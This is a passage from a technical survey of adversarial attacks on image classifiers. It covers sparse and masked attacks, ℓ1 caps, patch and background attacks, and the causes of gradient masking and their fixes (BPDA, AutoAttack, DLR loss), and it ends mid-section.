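Confining an attack to a central square relies on a guess about which pixels matter. Hu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *DDSA*, instead chose the pixels using Integrated Gradients, an attribution method that adds up the gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one. They attacked only the pixels whose scores exceeded a threshold. They wanted to test image streams efficiently, so their system also selects the images worth attacking.

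The networks were ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10 and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing. The table shows the attack success rates in percent.

| Dataset and attack | All pixels | 80% | 60% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, FGSM | 84.36 | 83.21 | 80.88 | 76.06 |
| CIFAR-10, PGD with 10 steps | 98.77 | 98.29 | 96.82 | 93.96 |
| CIFAR-10, PGD with 60 steps | 99.87 | 99.77 | 99.51 | 98.64 |
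| Fashion-MNIST, FGSM | 78.52 | 78.36 | 78.14 | 76.25 |
| Fashion-MNIST, PGD with 60 steps | 89.11 | 87.88 | 85.89 | 83.11 |

On CIFAR-10, 60-step PGD still succeeded more than 98% of the time when confined to 40% of the pixels, and its success rate fell far less than FGSM's. On Fashion-MNIST, PGD's success rate fell more than FGSM's, by 6.0 points compared with 2.3. Iterative attacks therefore do not always lose less from confinement, although PGD still succeeded more often than FGSM under every mask.

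Hu and colleagues do not state the budget or say whether the success rates include images that the network already misclassified. Forty percent of the pixels is a large region, and a large budget would make it easy to succeed there. They found that attacking the chosen pixels raised the loss more than attacking the same number of random ones. This is good evidence that the map finds pixels where the network is sensitive, but it is unsurprising, since both the map and the attack use the network's gradient.

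Qian, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Visually Imperceptible Adversarial Patch Attacks on Digital Images*, had earlier made a mask using Grad-CAM, which builds a coarse map from the network's last convolutional layer. The mask set pixels that scored below a threshold to zero and weighted the rest in proportion to their scores, so the attack concentrated on the highest-scoring pixels. It succeeded on 99.89% of the CIFAR-10 images that the network had originally classified correctly, with an average ℓ2 change of 0.40. Ordinary PGD with a budget of 16/255 succeeded on 93.18%, with an average change of 2.85. But the two attacks used different loss functions, and PGD did not try to minimise the ℓ2 change, so these differences cannot be attributed entirely to the mask.

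### Attacks that choose their own pixels

Under an ℓ0 limit, the attacker may completely change any k pixels, and the search has to find the mask as well as the new colours. Croce and Hein (2019), in *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks*, adapted PGD to this limit and called the result PGD₀. Each iteration works as follows:

1. Take a step along the gradient, divided by its ℓ1 norm, over the whole image.
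2. Clip every colour value to the valid range.
3. Work out, for each pixel, how much closer the projected image would be to the stepped one if that pixel kept its change.
4. Keep the changes to the k pixels with the largest values and restore all the others.

They also introduced CornerSearch, which uses no gradients. It tries eight extreme colours at every pixel, ranks these changes by their effect on the network's scores, and combines some of the highest-ranked ones.

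They then tested how adversarial training affects these attacks. The table gives robust accuracy in percent on 500 test images, with 10 changed pixels for CIFAR-10 and 15 for MNIST.

| Training | CIFAR-10, PGD₀ | CIFAR-10, CornerSearch | MNIST, PGD₀ | MNIST, CornerSearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 7.0 | 2.2 | 3.6 | 9.2 |
| ℓ∞ adversarial | 22.6 | 10.8 | 60.0 | 0.0 |
| ℓ2 adversarial | 25.4 | 13.8 | 34.0 | 55.4 |
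| ℓ0 adversarial | 54.8 | 46.0 | 74.6 | 39.8 |

Croce and Hein conclude that ℓ2 training partly protects against sparse attacks and that ℓ∞ training does not. The MNIST results strongly support this. Under the stronger attack in each row, ℓ2 training raised robust accuracy from 3.6% to 34.0%, and ℓ∞ training lowered it to zero. One would expect this if ℓ∞ training makes a network depend on a few high-contrast pixels, because a sparse attacker can replace exactly those pixels. But on CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ training helped a little, almost as much as ℓ2 training did.

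They also tested a sparse attack that is hard to see. It can alter more pixels, but it changes only their intensity, and only where the image already varies. With 100 altered pixels on CIFAR-10, the gradient version of this attack reduced the standard network's accuracy to 27.6%. Accuracy under the same attack was 53.2% with ℓ2 training and 50.4% with ℓ∞ training. Both kinds of training helped much more against this attack than against one that could set a pixel to any colour.

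Under this limit, a gradient attack can make a network look much more robust than it is. PGD₀ left the ℓ∞-trained MNIST network 60.0% accurate, but a search without gradients reduced its accuracy to zero. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) explains why this can happen. A gradient predicts the effect of a tiny change, but turning a pixel from dark to bright is a large change, and the prediction error can be as large as the predicted effect. The correlation between the predicted and actual effects of adding a pixel was only between 0.10 and 0.28 on nine CIFAR-10 networks, and between −0.21 and 0.04 on ImageNet networks.

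PGD₀ and another gradient method failed on 1.8 to 5.8 times as many images as the standard group of sparse attacks, which combines gradient methods with random search. Robust accuracies measured with PGD₀ alone may therefore be far too high. The paper's attack uses the gradient to propose which pixels to swap, but keeps a swap only if it improves the loss. In 17 of 18 settings, it beat the standard group or came within one percentage point of it. When it accepted every proposed swap, the share of images it failed on rose by 9 to 29 percentage points.

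Training a network directly against sparse attacks protects it better than training it against attacks bounded in another norm. *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (2025) reports 41.6% robust accuracy for a network trained directly on sparse attacks, when the attacker may change 10 pixels of an image from CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR with a hundred classes. A modified training method raised robust accuracy to 52.8% but lowered clean accuracy from 67.0% to 64.3%. Both robust accuracies were measured with the stronger group of attacks. With gradient attacks alone, the first network's robust accuracy would have been 56.8%.

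A sparse attack is not necessarily local, because the pixels it changes can be anywhere in the image. An attack that succeeds with ten pixels shows that changing a few pixels is enough to cause an error, but those pixels may be far apart.

### How concentrated an ℓ1 attack has to be

An ℓ1 limit allows the attacker either to make large changes to a few pixels or to spread small ones widely. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, tested whether the large changes are necessary. They kept the ℓ1 budget B and added a cap c on the change to each colour value:

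‖δ‖₁ ≤ B and ‖δ‖∞ ≤ c

With c = 1 the cap has no effect. They lowered c through 64/255, 32/255 and so on down to 2/255 to find the tightest cap at which an attack kept at least 95% of its uncapped success rate. All rates cover only images that the network originally classified correctly.

The three attacks were the ℓ1 version of Auto-PGD, a sparse gradient attack called SLIDE, and FMN, which looks for the smallest change that causes an error. The ℓ1 budget was 4 for the CIFAR datasets and 20 for ImageNet. Each cell gives the tightest cap in units of 1/255, then the success rates without and with the cap.

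| Standard network | Auto-PGD | SLIDE | FMN |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 16 (96.0% → 92.7%) | 32 (90.8% → 88.6%) | 16 (96.0% → 92.3%) |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | 8 (96.9% → 93.0%) | 32 (89.3% → 88.1%) | 16 (96.4% → 95.0%) |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 8 (97.5% → 93.9%) | 32 (93.3% → 91.8%) | 8 (96.2% → 92.4%) |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet | 2 (97.4% → 98.3%) | 8 (91.4% → 87.3%) | 2 (92.2% → 89.9%) |
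| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 4 (89.0% → 85.0%) | 8 (86.3% → 83.4%) | 8 (89.7% → 88.8%) |
| ImageNet, vision transformer | 4 (63.5% → 67.3%) | 8 (71.1% → 68.3%) | 16 (76.0% → 74.0%) |

A cap of 32/255 or less was thus enough in all 18 settings. In the earlier example of the white square and the faint tint, a linear classifier that used only the square would withstand any attack with a cap below 0.5, however large the ℓ1 budget, while a cap of 0.02 would be enough to erase the tint. The low caps in the table suggest that ordinary networks remain vulnerable through low-contrast features. These features need not cover the whole image. With a budget of 4 and a cap of 16/255, the attacker can use the whole budget on 64 of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image.

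The 95% criterion compares each attack with its own uncapped version, which was not always strong. Against the vision transformer, Auto-PGD succeeded on 63.5% of images without a cap and on 78.8% with a cap of 32/255. Any perturbation allowed under the cap is also allowed without it, so the uncapped search must have missed many adversarial examples. For SLIDE, the capped and uncapped versions also use different projection methods. Raising the criterion from 95% to 99% increases the median cap from 8/255 to 32/255.

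Results on adversarially trained networks were mixed. Auto-PGD met the criterion with a cap of 32/255 on a network trained against ℓ1 attacks and 64/255 on one trained against several norms. On two ℓ∞-trained networks, one for CIFAR-10 and one for ImageNet, it met the criterion only without a cap. This fits the linear analysis, since an attacker has to make large changes to fool a network that resists faint ones. But on the same ImageNet network, SLIDE met the criterion with changes capped at 4/255.

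Shirian and colleagues also tested the effect of applying a limit only after the attack had finished. On CIFAR-10, Auto-PGD succeeded on 92.2% of images when a cap of 16/255 applied throughout the attack, and on 46.7% when they ran it without a cap and then clipped the result to 16/255. For FMN, the figures were 91.9% and 3.8%. Cropping a finished attack to a region is likely to underestimate that region's vulnerability in the same way.

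In *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary Lp Norms in Adversarial Attacks*, Duhme, Eilers and Jiang (2026) studied attacks constrained by ℓp norms with p between 1 and 2. They found that p values of 1.3 to 1.5 gave the best compromise between changing few pixels and changing neighbouring pixels by similar amounts.

### Attacks that avoid the object

Some older experiments kept the attack away from the object. *LaVAN* (Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg, 2018) replaced a 42-by-42-pixel square near a corner of a 299-by-299 image, about 2% of its area, with visible noise. Each step followed the gradient towards a chosen wrong class and away from the class the network currently ranked highest. The attack had no limit on the size of the change, and in one version the noise could take values outside the valid range for an image.

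In tests on about a hundred combinations of image, target class and position, that version made Inception v3 choose the target class with at least 90% confidence in 79% of cases. The target was the top class in 91%, and the prediction changed from the original class in 98%. Moving the noise by a single pixel brought back the original class with high confidence.

Karmon and colleagues trained each patch on many images and positions so that it would work on others. They made 14 patches with valid colours and placed each in the bottom right corner of 100 new images. The network predicted the target class in 74.1% of cases and a class other than the original in 78.9%. Certified patch defences aim to rule out this kind of attack. Because the patch is known to cause the error, it can also be used to test attribution maps. *LaVAN* found that gradients often did not single out the patch, and *Fooling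 Network Interpretation in Image Classification* (2018) describes patches designed so that Grad-CAM does not highlight them. However, *Attribution-driven Causal Analysis for Detection of Adversarial Examples* (2019) found most high-scoring pixels inside the patches it tested.

A background attack can also be hard to see. Rothberg, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Localized Adversarial Training for Increased Accuracy and Robustness in Image Classification*, used a detection network to draw a box around the object, then set PGD's perturbation budget to zero inside the box. They attacked nine images on Inception v3, which had classified eight of them correctly. After the attack, the correct class was not among Inception v3's top ten predictions for any image, and its average confidence in that class had fallen from 0.71 to 0.0002. The attack changed 49% of the pixels on average, but only 15.5%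 in a picture of a hammer. Nine images are too few for a reliable success rate, but they show that such attacks exist.

Rothberg and colleagues then trained small networks on images with attacked backgrounds, hoping to make them rely on the object. They treated everything outside the middle of the image as background and allowed changes of up to 0.3. The table gives the average loss for the CIFAR-10 networks, where lower is better.

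| Training | Clean images | Whole-image attack | Background attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.214 | 54.00 | 2.96 |
| Whole-image adversarial | 0.405 | 2.34 | 0.52 |
| Background adversarial | 0.211 | 45.37 | 0.23 |

On CIFAR-10, background training protected the network against background attacks without raising its loss on clean images, whereas whole-image training nearly doubled that loss. The improvement on clean images was under 2%, small enough to be chance. Background training left the network almost as exposed to a whole-image attack as before, but on MNIST it protected against both kinds of attack.

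The background attack may have been weak. It left the standard CIFAR-10 network 59.26% accurate, which is surprisingly high for a budget of 0.3. In the published training algorithm, PGD first produces noise for the whole image, and clipping then removes it from the protected pixels. If the evaluation did the same, the attack never optimised the background changes to work alone.

### Swaying a decision and supporting it

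Rothberg and colleagues took their results as evidence that networks depend too much on backgrounds. But as with the one-pixel attack, success shows only that altering a region can change the decision, not that the original prediction relied on the region's original content. LaVAN's noise could override the rest of the picture from a corner, but this is no evidence that the network had used that corner to recognise the object.

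In a linear classifier, how far an attacker can shift the score by changing a region depends on the budget and the region's weights, whereas how much the region supports the prediction depends on its weights and its contrast. An attack with a small budget can therefore fail on the region that matters most. At 8/255, for example, masked PGD cannot change the prediction of the classifier that uses only the white square.

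To find out what a prediction relied on, an experimenter has to remove the region's content rather than search for the most harmful replacement, as an attack does. Qian and colleagues did both on CIFAR-10. Accuracy fell by no more than 3% when they kept the region chosen by Grad-CAM and set everything else to zero, and by at least 60% when they set only that region to zero. This is much better evidence of reliance than the attack's success rate, but the region was large. Their attack changed an average of 2,333 of the 3,072 values, or about three quarters of the image.

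They also raised the threshold so that the mask covered fewer pixels, and found that the attack succeeded just as often. They concluded that the highest-scoring pixels mainly determine the classification. But the attack shows only that changing those pixels is enough to change the classification. To support the stronger conclusion, they would need to repeat the blanking test on the smaller regions.

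## Why gradient attacks fail when a better attack exists

Accuracy measured under an attack is only an upper bound on a classifier's true robust accuracy, because the attack can fail on an image for which an adversarial example exists. The gap can be large. For example, one digit network kept 60% accuracy under a sparse gradient attack but fell to zero under a search that didn't use gradients.

An adversarial example proves that an image is vulnerable, but a failed attack proves very little without a mathematical guarantee. Croce and Hein tested a digit classifier whose robust accuracy was proven to be at least 93.32% at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3. Its accuracy under their attacks was 93.96%, so the attacks can have missed adversarial examples for at most 0.64% of the images. Guarantees this tight are rare, and for most networks the only option is to look for signs that the search went wrong.

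### A patch classifier that PGD cannot fool

A small invented classifier shows how a search can fail completely. Pixels lie between −0.5 and 0.5, and the background is 0. Images of class A contain an 8 by 8 patch at +0.5, and images of class B contain one at −0.5. The patch can be anywhere. The classifier adds up the pixels in every 8 by 8 window and computes two scores:

score of A = 1 + the largest ReLU(sum − 16) over all windows

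score of B = the largest ReLU(−sum − 16) over all windows

ReLU, the most common non-linear step in neural networks, replaces negative numbers with 0 and leaves the rest unchanged. With a threshold of 16, a patch has an effect only if it is at more than half its normal strength. The constant 1 makes A the default answer. The classifier is right on every clean image. For an image of class A, it gives A a score of 17 and B a score of 0. For an image of class B, it gives A a score of 1 and B a score of 16.

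An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 can lower A's patch to 0.2, which brings its sum to 12.8, so the classifier no longer detects it. Within the same budget, the attacker can also darken a window elsewhere to −0.3, which brings that window's sum to −19.2 and B's score to 3.2.

| Image | A's patch | Elsewhere | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.5 | 0 | 17 | 0 |
| After PGD | 0.23 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
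| A erased and B written | 0.2 | One window at −0.3 | 1 | 3.2 |

PGD finds only half of this attack. With two classes, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is

∇ₓL = (p_A − 1) · ∇ₓ(score of A) + p_B · ∇ₓ(score of B)

where p_A and p_B are the probabilities of the two classes. The first term tells PGD to darken A's patch. The second term is zero, because darkening a background pixel slightly leaves B's score at 0. With steps of 0.03, PGD needs nine steps to lower the patch to 0.23 and its sum to 14.7. A's score then has no slope either, so the attack stops, with A still ahead by 1 to 0.

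The successful attack exists at any budget above 17/64, or about 0.266. PGD from the original image fails at every budget, even one that lets it set every pixel to any value. Targeting class B does not help, because B's score still has zero gradient. Random starts are almost useless too. If each background pixel starts at a random value between −0.3 and 0.3, the sum of a window has a standard deviation of about 1.4, but it would have to reach −16. In a 224 by 224 pixel image, the chance that any window reaches −16 is less than one in 10³⁶.

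A linear classifier that summed the pixels of a patch at a fixed position would withstand any attack with a budget below 0.5. The patch classifier is therefore less robust than the linear one, although it looks much more robust under PGD.

### Smoothing the gradient or starting elsewhere

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner introduced Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA), a general method for handling missing gradients, in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018). The attacker computes the network's output as usual, but replaces the part without a usable gradient with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. They found that using the approximation to compute the output as well works much less well, or not at all, because the attack then optimises against a different network.

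For the patch classifier, the attacker can replace ReLU(u) on the backward pass with 8 · log(1 + e^(u/8)), which has a slope of 0.12 at u = −16 instead of zero, and replace the maximum with a weighted average over all windows. The gradient at every pixel then points towards darkening it. Ten steps of 0.03 darken the whole image by 0.3, and the true scores become 1 and 3.2. The patch is still brighter than its surroundings by the same amount, so the classifier is clearly wrong.

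Another fix is to start from an image of class B, which *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) lists among the standard starting points for gradient attacks. If B's patch is in a different place from A's, projecting this image into the budget around the original raises B's patch from −0.5 to −0.3 and sets A's patch to 0.2. The result is already an adversarial example before the attack takes a step. If the two patches are in the same place, projection sets that patch to 0.2 and the attack is stuck again, so several images are worth trying.

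Only some gradient-free attacks can solve the problem. Square Attack tries large changes to random squares and keeps the ones that help, so it should soon darken a background window enough. Simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA) estimates a slope by comparing the network's output at two nearby images. Near the original image, B's score is 0 at both, so SPSA would fail for the same reason as PGD. A failed SPSA attack is therefore weak evidence that a network has no hidden thresholds.

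The patch classifier is an extreme case. Trained networks usually have many overlapping detectors, and at least some of them pass a gradient back to the pixels.

### Maximum pooling and hard selection

A maximum-pooling layer passes on only the largest value in a group and sends the gradient back only to the location that value came from. In the patch classifier, this mainly slows the attack. If an image contains five A patches of nearly equal brightness, PGD darkens one until another becomes the largest, then switches to that one. Bringing all five below the threshold takes about 45 steps instead of nine, so an attack with 40 steps would stop too early.

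Some networks go further and classify only a few crops of the image. This hard selection gives no useful gradient, because a tiny change to the image either leaves a crop where it is or makes it jump. One such network, Saccader, chooses several patches of 77 by 77 pixels. *Saccader* (2019) reports tests on 3,906 ImageNet photographs with a small ℓ∞ budget of 2/255, using up to 300 steps of PGD and a separate SPSA attack. The table gives accuracy in percent.

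| Network | Clean | PGD | SPSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saccader | 70.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| DRAM, an earlier network that looks at crops in turn | 66.6 | 0.9 | 5.2 |
| BagNet-77, which combines evidence from local patches | 72.0 | 5.5 | 0.6 |
| ResNet-50 | 76.7 | 0.0 | 0.1 |

Hard selection gave almost no protection. PGD could not calculate how to move the crops, but it could still use the classifier's gradient to change their contents, and that was enough. This might not work if the selected crop contained a mark too bright to erase. The attacker would then have to move the selection to another part of the image, and PGD has no gradient to guide that change.

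BagNet-77 has no hard selection, yet SPSA beat PGD on it by about five percentage points. An attack with access to the gradient should normally do at least as well as one without it, so this is a mild sign of gradient masking in a network built on local evidence. If PGD had been the only attack used, BagNet-77 would have looked like the most robust of the four networks.

### Saturated losses

The cross-entropy gradient can vanish even where the scores have a useful slope. With more than two classes it is

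∇ₓL = (p_y − 1) · ∇ₓz_y + Σ p_i · ∇ₓz_i

where y is the correct class, z the logits, and the sum runs over the other classes. When the network is nearly certain, p_y is close to 1 and every other p_i is close to 0, so all the terms are tiny. Taking signs would still give full-size steps, but a computer may round the values to exactly zero.

This can happen to the patch classifier. With scores of 17 and 0, p_A is about 1 − 0.00000004, which ordinary 32-bit arithmetic can round to 1. PGD would then take no step from the original image. A random start fixes this because clipping prevents the noise from brightening A's patch, so the noise lowers A's score to about 12. PGD can then erase the patch, but it still cannot write B.

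Multiplying all of a network's logits by 1,000 changes none of its decisions but can make its cross-entropy gradient vanish. Croce and Hein tested a published CIFAR-10 defence where almost every entry of the gradient was zero. Dividing the logits by a constant restored the gradient and made PGD much more effective. With cross-entropy and the original logits, even Auto-PGD left the network 79.67% accurate, while their full set of attacks reduced its accuracy to 40.22%.

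Carlini and Wagner's loss avoids the problem by using the logits directly:

CW = −z_y + the largest z_i among the other classes

It is positive exactly when the prediction is wrong. However, its size still depends on the scale of the logits, so an extreme scale could cause trouble. Croce and Hein therefore proposed the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

DLR = −(z_y − the largest z_i among the other classes) / (z_π1 − z_π3)

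Here z_π1 and z_π3 are the largest and third-largest logits. The result doesn't change if all the logits are shifted by the same constant or multiplied by the same positive constant. Across 43 networks trained for ℓ∞ robustness, accuracy after an attack with the CW loss was up to 21 percentage points higher than after an attack with DLR on the same network, and never more than 5 points lower.

No single loss is best everywhere. Pintor and colleagues ran Auto-PGD on 100 test images against a defence that tries to detect adversarial images, and found robust accuracy of 3% with cross-entropy but 68% with DLR. Changing the loss cannot help where the logits are flat. For example, once PGD has erased A's patch, any loss calculated from the two scores has a gradient of zero.

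### Step sizes and unfinished searches

In a run of 100 steps, Auto-PGD checks its progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the steps since the previous check raised the loss, or if the previous check left the step size unchanged and the best loss has not improved since. The long early intervals allow a wide search, and the shorter later ones refine the best image found. Each move also includes a quarter of the previous one as momentum.

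Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six versions of PGD on the same 43 networks. It beat the best of the six on 32 networks with cross-entropy and on 35 with DLR. Most of the exceptions were networks with masked gradients, where a fixed step of 2ε, the largest they tried, worked best. A long step can sometimes cross a flat or jagged area that would stop a short one.

Pintor and colleagues show how much an attack's settings can change the measured accuracy. The original test of one defence, a group of networks that vote, used ten steps of PGD and left it 48% accurate. With 100 steps, accuracy fell to zero. In another evaluation, PGD did not normalise the gradient's length, so the steps were tiny wherever the gradient was small. Normalising the gradient and doubling the number of steps to 100 reduced accuracy from 77% to 1%.

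Gradient attacks can also fail because of a programming error. PGD in four widely used software libraries returned the last image of the search even when an earlier one had fooled the network. For one defence that randomly transforms its input, this error discarded a successful adversarial example on 33% of the test images.

### Combining different attacks

Since different attacks fail for different reasons, Croce and Hein combined four of them into AutoAttack, which has no settings to tune:

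- Auto-PGD with cross-entropy
- Auto-PGD with a targeted form of DLR, aimed at nine wrong classes in turn
- FAB, a gradient attack that looks for the smallest change that causes an error
- Square Attack, with up to 5,000 queries per image

AutoAttack combines four attacks, and an image counts as robust only if all four fail. Croce and Hein ran it on 49 published networks without random components. For 48 of them, robust accuracy was lower than the designers had reported, and for 13 the difference exceeded 10 percentage points.

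One CIFAR-10 defence shows why it matters to test with different attacks. FAB did not fool it on any image it had originally classified correctly. The two versions of Auto-PGD reduced its accuracy to 39.99% and 32.34%, and Square Attack reduced it to 20.44%. The four attacks together reduced it to 18.50%, compared with the 52.4% its designers had reported. On another network, accuracy was 89.48% under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy and 0% under the DLR version.

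Square Attack was also the strongest or joint strongest of the four attacks on all nine MNIST networks. The digits consist of nearly black and nearly white pixels, and the budget was 0.3, so an attacker can make large local changes whose effects a gradient predicts badly. This probably explains part of the result, though Croce and Hein did not test it.

### Which check catches which cause

Athalye and colleagues use the term "obfuscated gradients" for gradient masking that follows from the design of a defence. They distinguish gradients that are missing or wrong, gradients that vary at random, and gradients that vanish or explode in very deep computations. Seven of the nine defences they examined from one 2018 conference relied on obfuscated gradients. Their attacks broke six of these completely and one partially.

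They also list five warning signs:

- A single-step attack does better than an iterative one.
- An attack without gradients does better than one with them.
- An attack with an unlimited budget does not always succeed.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed.
- Increasing the budget does not increase the success rate.

The patch classifier shows only some of these signs. An unlimited budget does not help PGD, and Square Attack should beat it. But a single step does no better than many, and random sampling finds no adversarial examples. An evaluator who ran only the last two checks would conclude the gradients were fine.

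Pintor and colleagues turned similar signs into automatic tests. For example, they detect an unfinished search by checking whether the last ten steps contributed at least 1% of the total improvement in the loss. The table combines these tests with the causes described above.

| Cause | Sign of the problem | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold with no slope | PGD fails even with an unlimited budget, or Square Attack beats it | Smooth the threshold on the backward pass, or start from an image of another class |
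| Maximum pooling | Accuracy keeps falling as the number of steps rises | Take more steps, or use a weighted average on the backward pass |
| Hard selection | An attack without gradients beats PGD | Attack the selected crops, and use a smooth approximation of the selection |
| Saturated cross-entropy | Many gradient entries are exactly zero, and rescaling the logits changes the result | Use the CW or DLR loss |
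| Poor step size | The loss is still rising at the end | Use Auto-PGD, or take more steps |
| Several local maxima | Different starting points give different results | Use more restarts and several target classes |
| Attack ignores part of the defence | Images fool a simplified copy but not the real network | Include every part of the defence in the attack |

Attacks on randomised defences also need to average the gradient over many random draws. The same method can smooth a jagged loss. Pintor and colleagues used it against k-winners-take-all, a defence in which each layer keeps only its largest activations. Averaging over 2,000 noisy copies, together with more steps and a corrected implementation, reduced robust accuracy from 67% to 9%. PGD would still fail on the patch classifier with this averaging, because noise of the size they used, 8/255, typically shifts the sum of a window by about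 0.25, and B's threshold is 16 away.

The unlimited-budget check is the most relevant one for small features. Pintor and colleagues applied it to six published robust networks, using ten images for each. Auto-PGD failed on two to five images for five of the networks and on all ten for the sixth. Pintor and colleagues conclude that all six evaluations are unreliable. Because a large enough budget includes images of every class, the failures show that the search can get stuck, but they do not show that it missed anything at the normal budget of 8/255, where it covers a much smaller region.

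### Sequential attention

Several researchers have built networks that look at an image in stages, hoping that this would make them more robust, as human vision seems to be. In *Towards Robust Image Classification Using Sequential Attention Models* (2019), Zoran, Chrzanowski and colleagues added an attention mechanism to a ResNet-152. The ResNet turns the image into a 28 by 28 grid of features. A second network examines the grid several times, each time computing a weighted average of the features across locations. The weights are smooth functions of the image (soft attention), so the gradient can pass through them. They called the model S3TA and trained it adversarially.

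The strongest version looks at the image 16 times. The table compares its percentage accuracy with that of two other adversarially trained networks, an ordinary ResNet-152 and DENOISE, which filters noise from its internal features. The attacks have an ℓ∞ budget of 16/255, and the targeted ones aim at a randomly chosen class.

| Attack | ResNet-152 | DENOISE | S3TA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted PGD, 1,000 steps | 36.18 | 43.39 | 46.11 |
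| Targeted PGD, 1,000 steps, best of 100 starts | 35.75 | 41.37 | 45.78 |
| Targeted attack using Adam, 250 steps | 26.38 | 32.99 | 36.83 |
| Targeted SPSA, 100 iterations | 61.90 | 63.70 | 59.60 |
| Untargeted PGD, 200 steps | 6.3 | 7.5 | 9.8 |

Zoran and colleagues checked for gradient masking more thoroughly than most. Increasing the number of steps to 10,000 left S3TA's accuracy at 46.20% on a sample of 2,200 images, and the loss around the images they plotted was smooth. SPSA was a less effective attack than PGD, which they took as further evidence against masking.

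The attack using Adam, an optimiser that adapts its step size to each pixel, lowered accuracy on all three networks by about ten points more than PGD, although it took far fewer steps than the longest PGD attacks. The many steps and restarts had made PGD seem more thorough than it was. S3TA still kept its lead, so the weakness of PGD does not explain S3TA's advantage over the other two networks.

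The untargeted attack had an even larger effect, leaving S3TA only 9.8% accurate. The model's robustness was therefore mostly to attacks that tried to steer it towards one random class out of a thousand.

Zoran and colleagues acknowledge that PGD may not be the most suitable attack on a sequential network. They noticed that some successful attacks drew some of the network's attention from the object to a patch of background that slightly resembled the target class. An attack designed to do this might be stronger, but they did not try one. No later independent evaluation of S3TA appears to have been published.

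### Retinal fixations

Reddy, Pant and colleagues (2020) imitated the eye more directly in *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Adversarial Robustness*. Their retinal model samples the image densely around a fixation point and more sparsely further away. It repeats this for five fixation points and averages the logits. A second, "cortical" model takes crops of four sizes around each point and shrinks the larger three to the size of the smallest.

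Most of the attacks used only five steps of PGD, although 20 steps and Adam were also tried. At budgets of up to 0.02, the two models were up to about 30 percentage points more accurate than the best ordinary network, but they showed no clear benefit at larger budgets. On CIFAR-10, the accuracy of all the models without adversarial training fell to about 0% at a budget of 0.05.

Reddy and colleagues ran most of the checks that Athalye and colleagues recommend. A very large budget reduced accuracy to zero, iterative attacks did at least as well as single-step ones, and PGD beat both BPDA and attacks without access to the gradient. The gradient passed through the whole sampling process. These results make severe gradient masking unlikely, but they do not show that five steps were enough to measure robustness accurately.

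Shah and Raj (2023), in *Training on Foveated Images Improves Robustness to Adversarial Attacks*, later trained their own version of the retinal model and attacked it with 25 steps of Auto-PGD. On ImageNet it was 2.2% accurate, compared with 0.1% for an ordinary ResNet and 43.5% for an adversarially trained one. The ℓ∞ limits they describe for these tests were small, from 0.002 to 0.008. Shah and Raj used a different ResNet and chose the fixation points with a model of human gaze, so this was not an exact replication. The largest gains in 2020 may also have come from easier datasets of 10 or 100 classes. Still, the benefit on full ImageNet seems to be very small.

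The paper's own model blurs the image and fades its colours away from the fixation point. It did better, at 17.2%, but noise added during training contributed more to its robustness than the blurring did.

### Attacks borrowed from another network

Some impressive robustness results for networks that focus on small regions come from attacks that never used those networks' gradients. In *On Inherent Adversarial Robustness of Active Vision Systems*, Mukherjee, Ibrayev and Roy (2024) tested GFNet, which first examines a shrunken copy of the image and then a series of crops. They created adversarial images by running PGD on one network with a budget of 8/255, then tested other networks on those images.

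On images made to fool a ResNet-34, a ResNet-50 had an accuracy of 31.46% and GFNet 57.82%. With images made to fool the ResNet-50, its accuracy fell to 0.00%, while GFNet's was 51.85%. The second comparison is weak evidence of which design is more robust, because the attack used the ResNet-50's gradient but not GFNet's.

Mukherjee and colleagues explicitly assume an attacker who does not know the network, and GFNet has a real advantage against that attacker. But *Saccader* also takes crops, and its accuracy fell to almost zero when the attack could use its classifier's gradient. GFNet needs a similar test before anyone can call it robust in the usual sense.

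### Attacks from 2025 and 2026

Recent improvements to Auto-PGD mostly concern the loss. MOS-Attack (2025) optimises several losses at once. The 2026 attack by Al-Najjar and Jelasity switches from one loss to another. Its simplest version computes the first gradient with cross-entropy and the rest with DLR. A stronger version begins with a few steps that push the image away from the class the network ranks tenth. It rechecks which class is tenth at each step and switches to ordinary DLR once that class stops changing.

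The order in which the attack uses its two losses affects its strength. On a robust network for Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, standard Auto-PGD left 37.43% accuracy with cross-entropy and 32.52% with DLR. The new version, which switches from cross-entropy to DLR, left 31.40%, close to the 31.28% of a targeted attack that took five times as long. Reversing the order left 36.45%. Across twelve robust networks, the new attack came within 0.2 percentage points of the targeted one on eleven and within 0.7 on the other.

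A poor choice of loss inflated robust accuracy by about six points even on a recent adversarially trained network. This is far less than the errors of 50 points or more in some older evaluations. But none of these twelve networks has deliberately obstructed gradients, and two gradient attacks can agree even when both miss some adversarial examples.

The 2026 sparse attack described earlier is more relevant to small features. It uses the gradient to choose candidate pixel swaps, then checks each one against the actual loss. On the patch classifier, it would still need another way to find candidates, because every background pixel has a gradient of zero and no single pixel change can bring a window to B's threshold.

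## Observations on photographs and medical scans

Gradient attacks succeed on some images and fail on others even when the network and the budget stay the same. Researchers have used this variation to look for effects of object size. They sort existing images by what they contain, rather than planting a cue, and compare how easily an attack succeeds on each group. The images are realistic, but small objects also tend to differ from large ones in contrast and background, and in how hard they are to recognise.

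### Object area and texture in ImageNet

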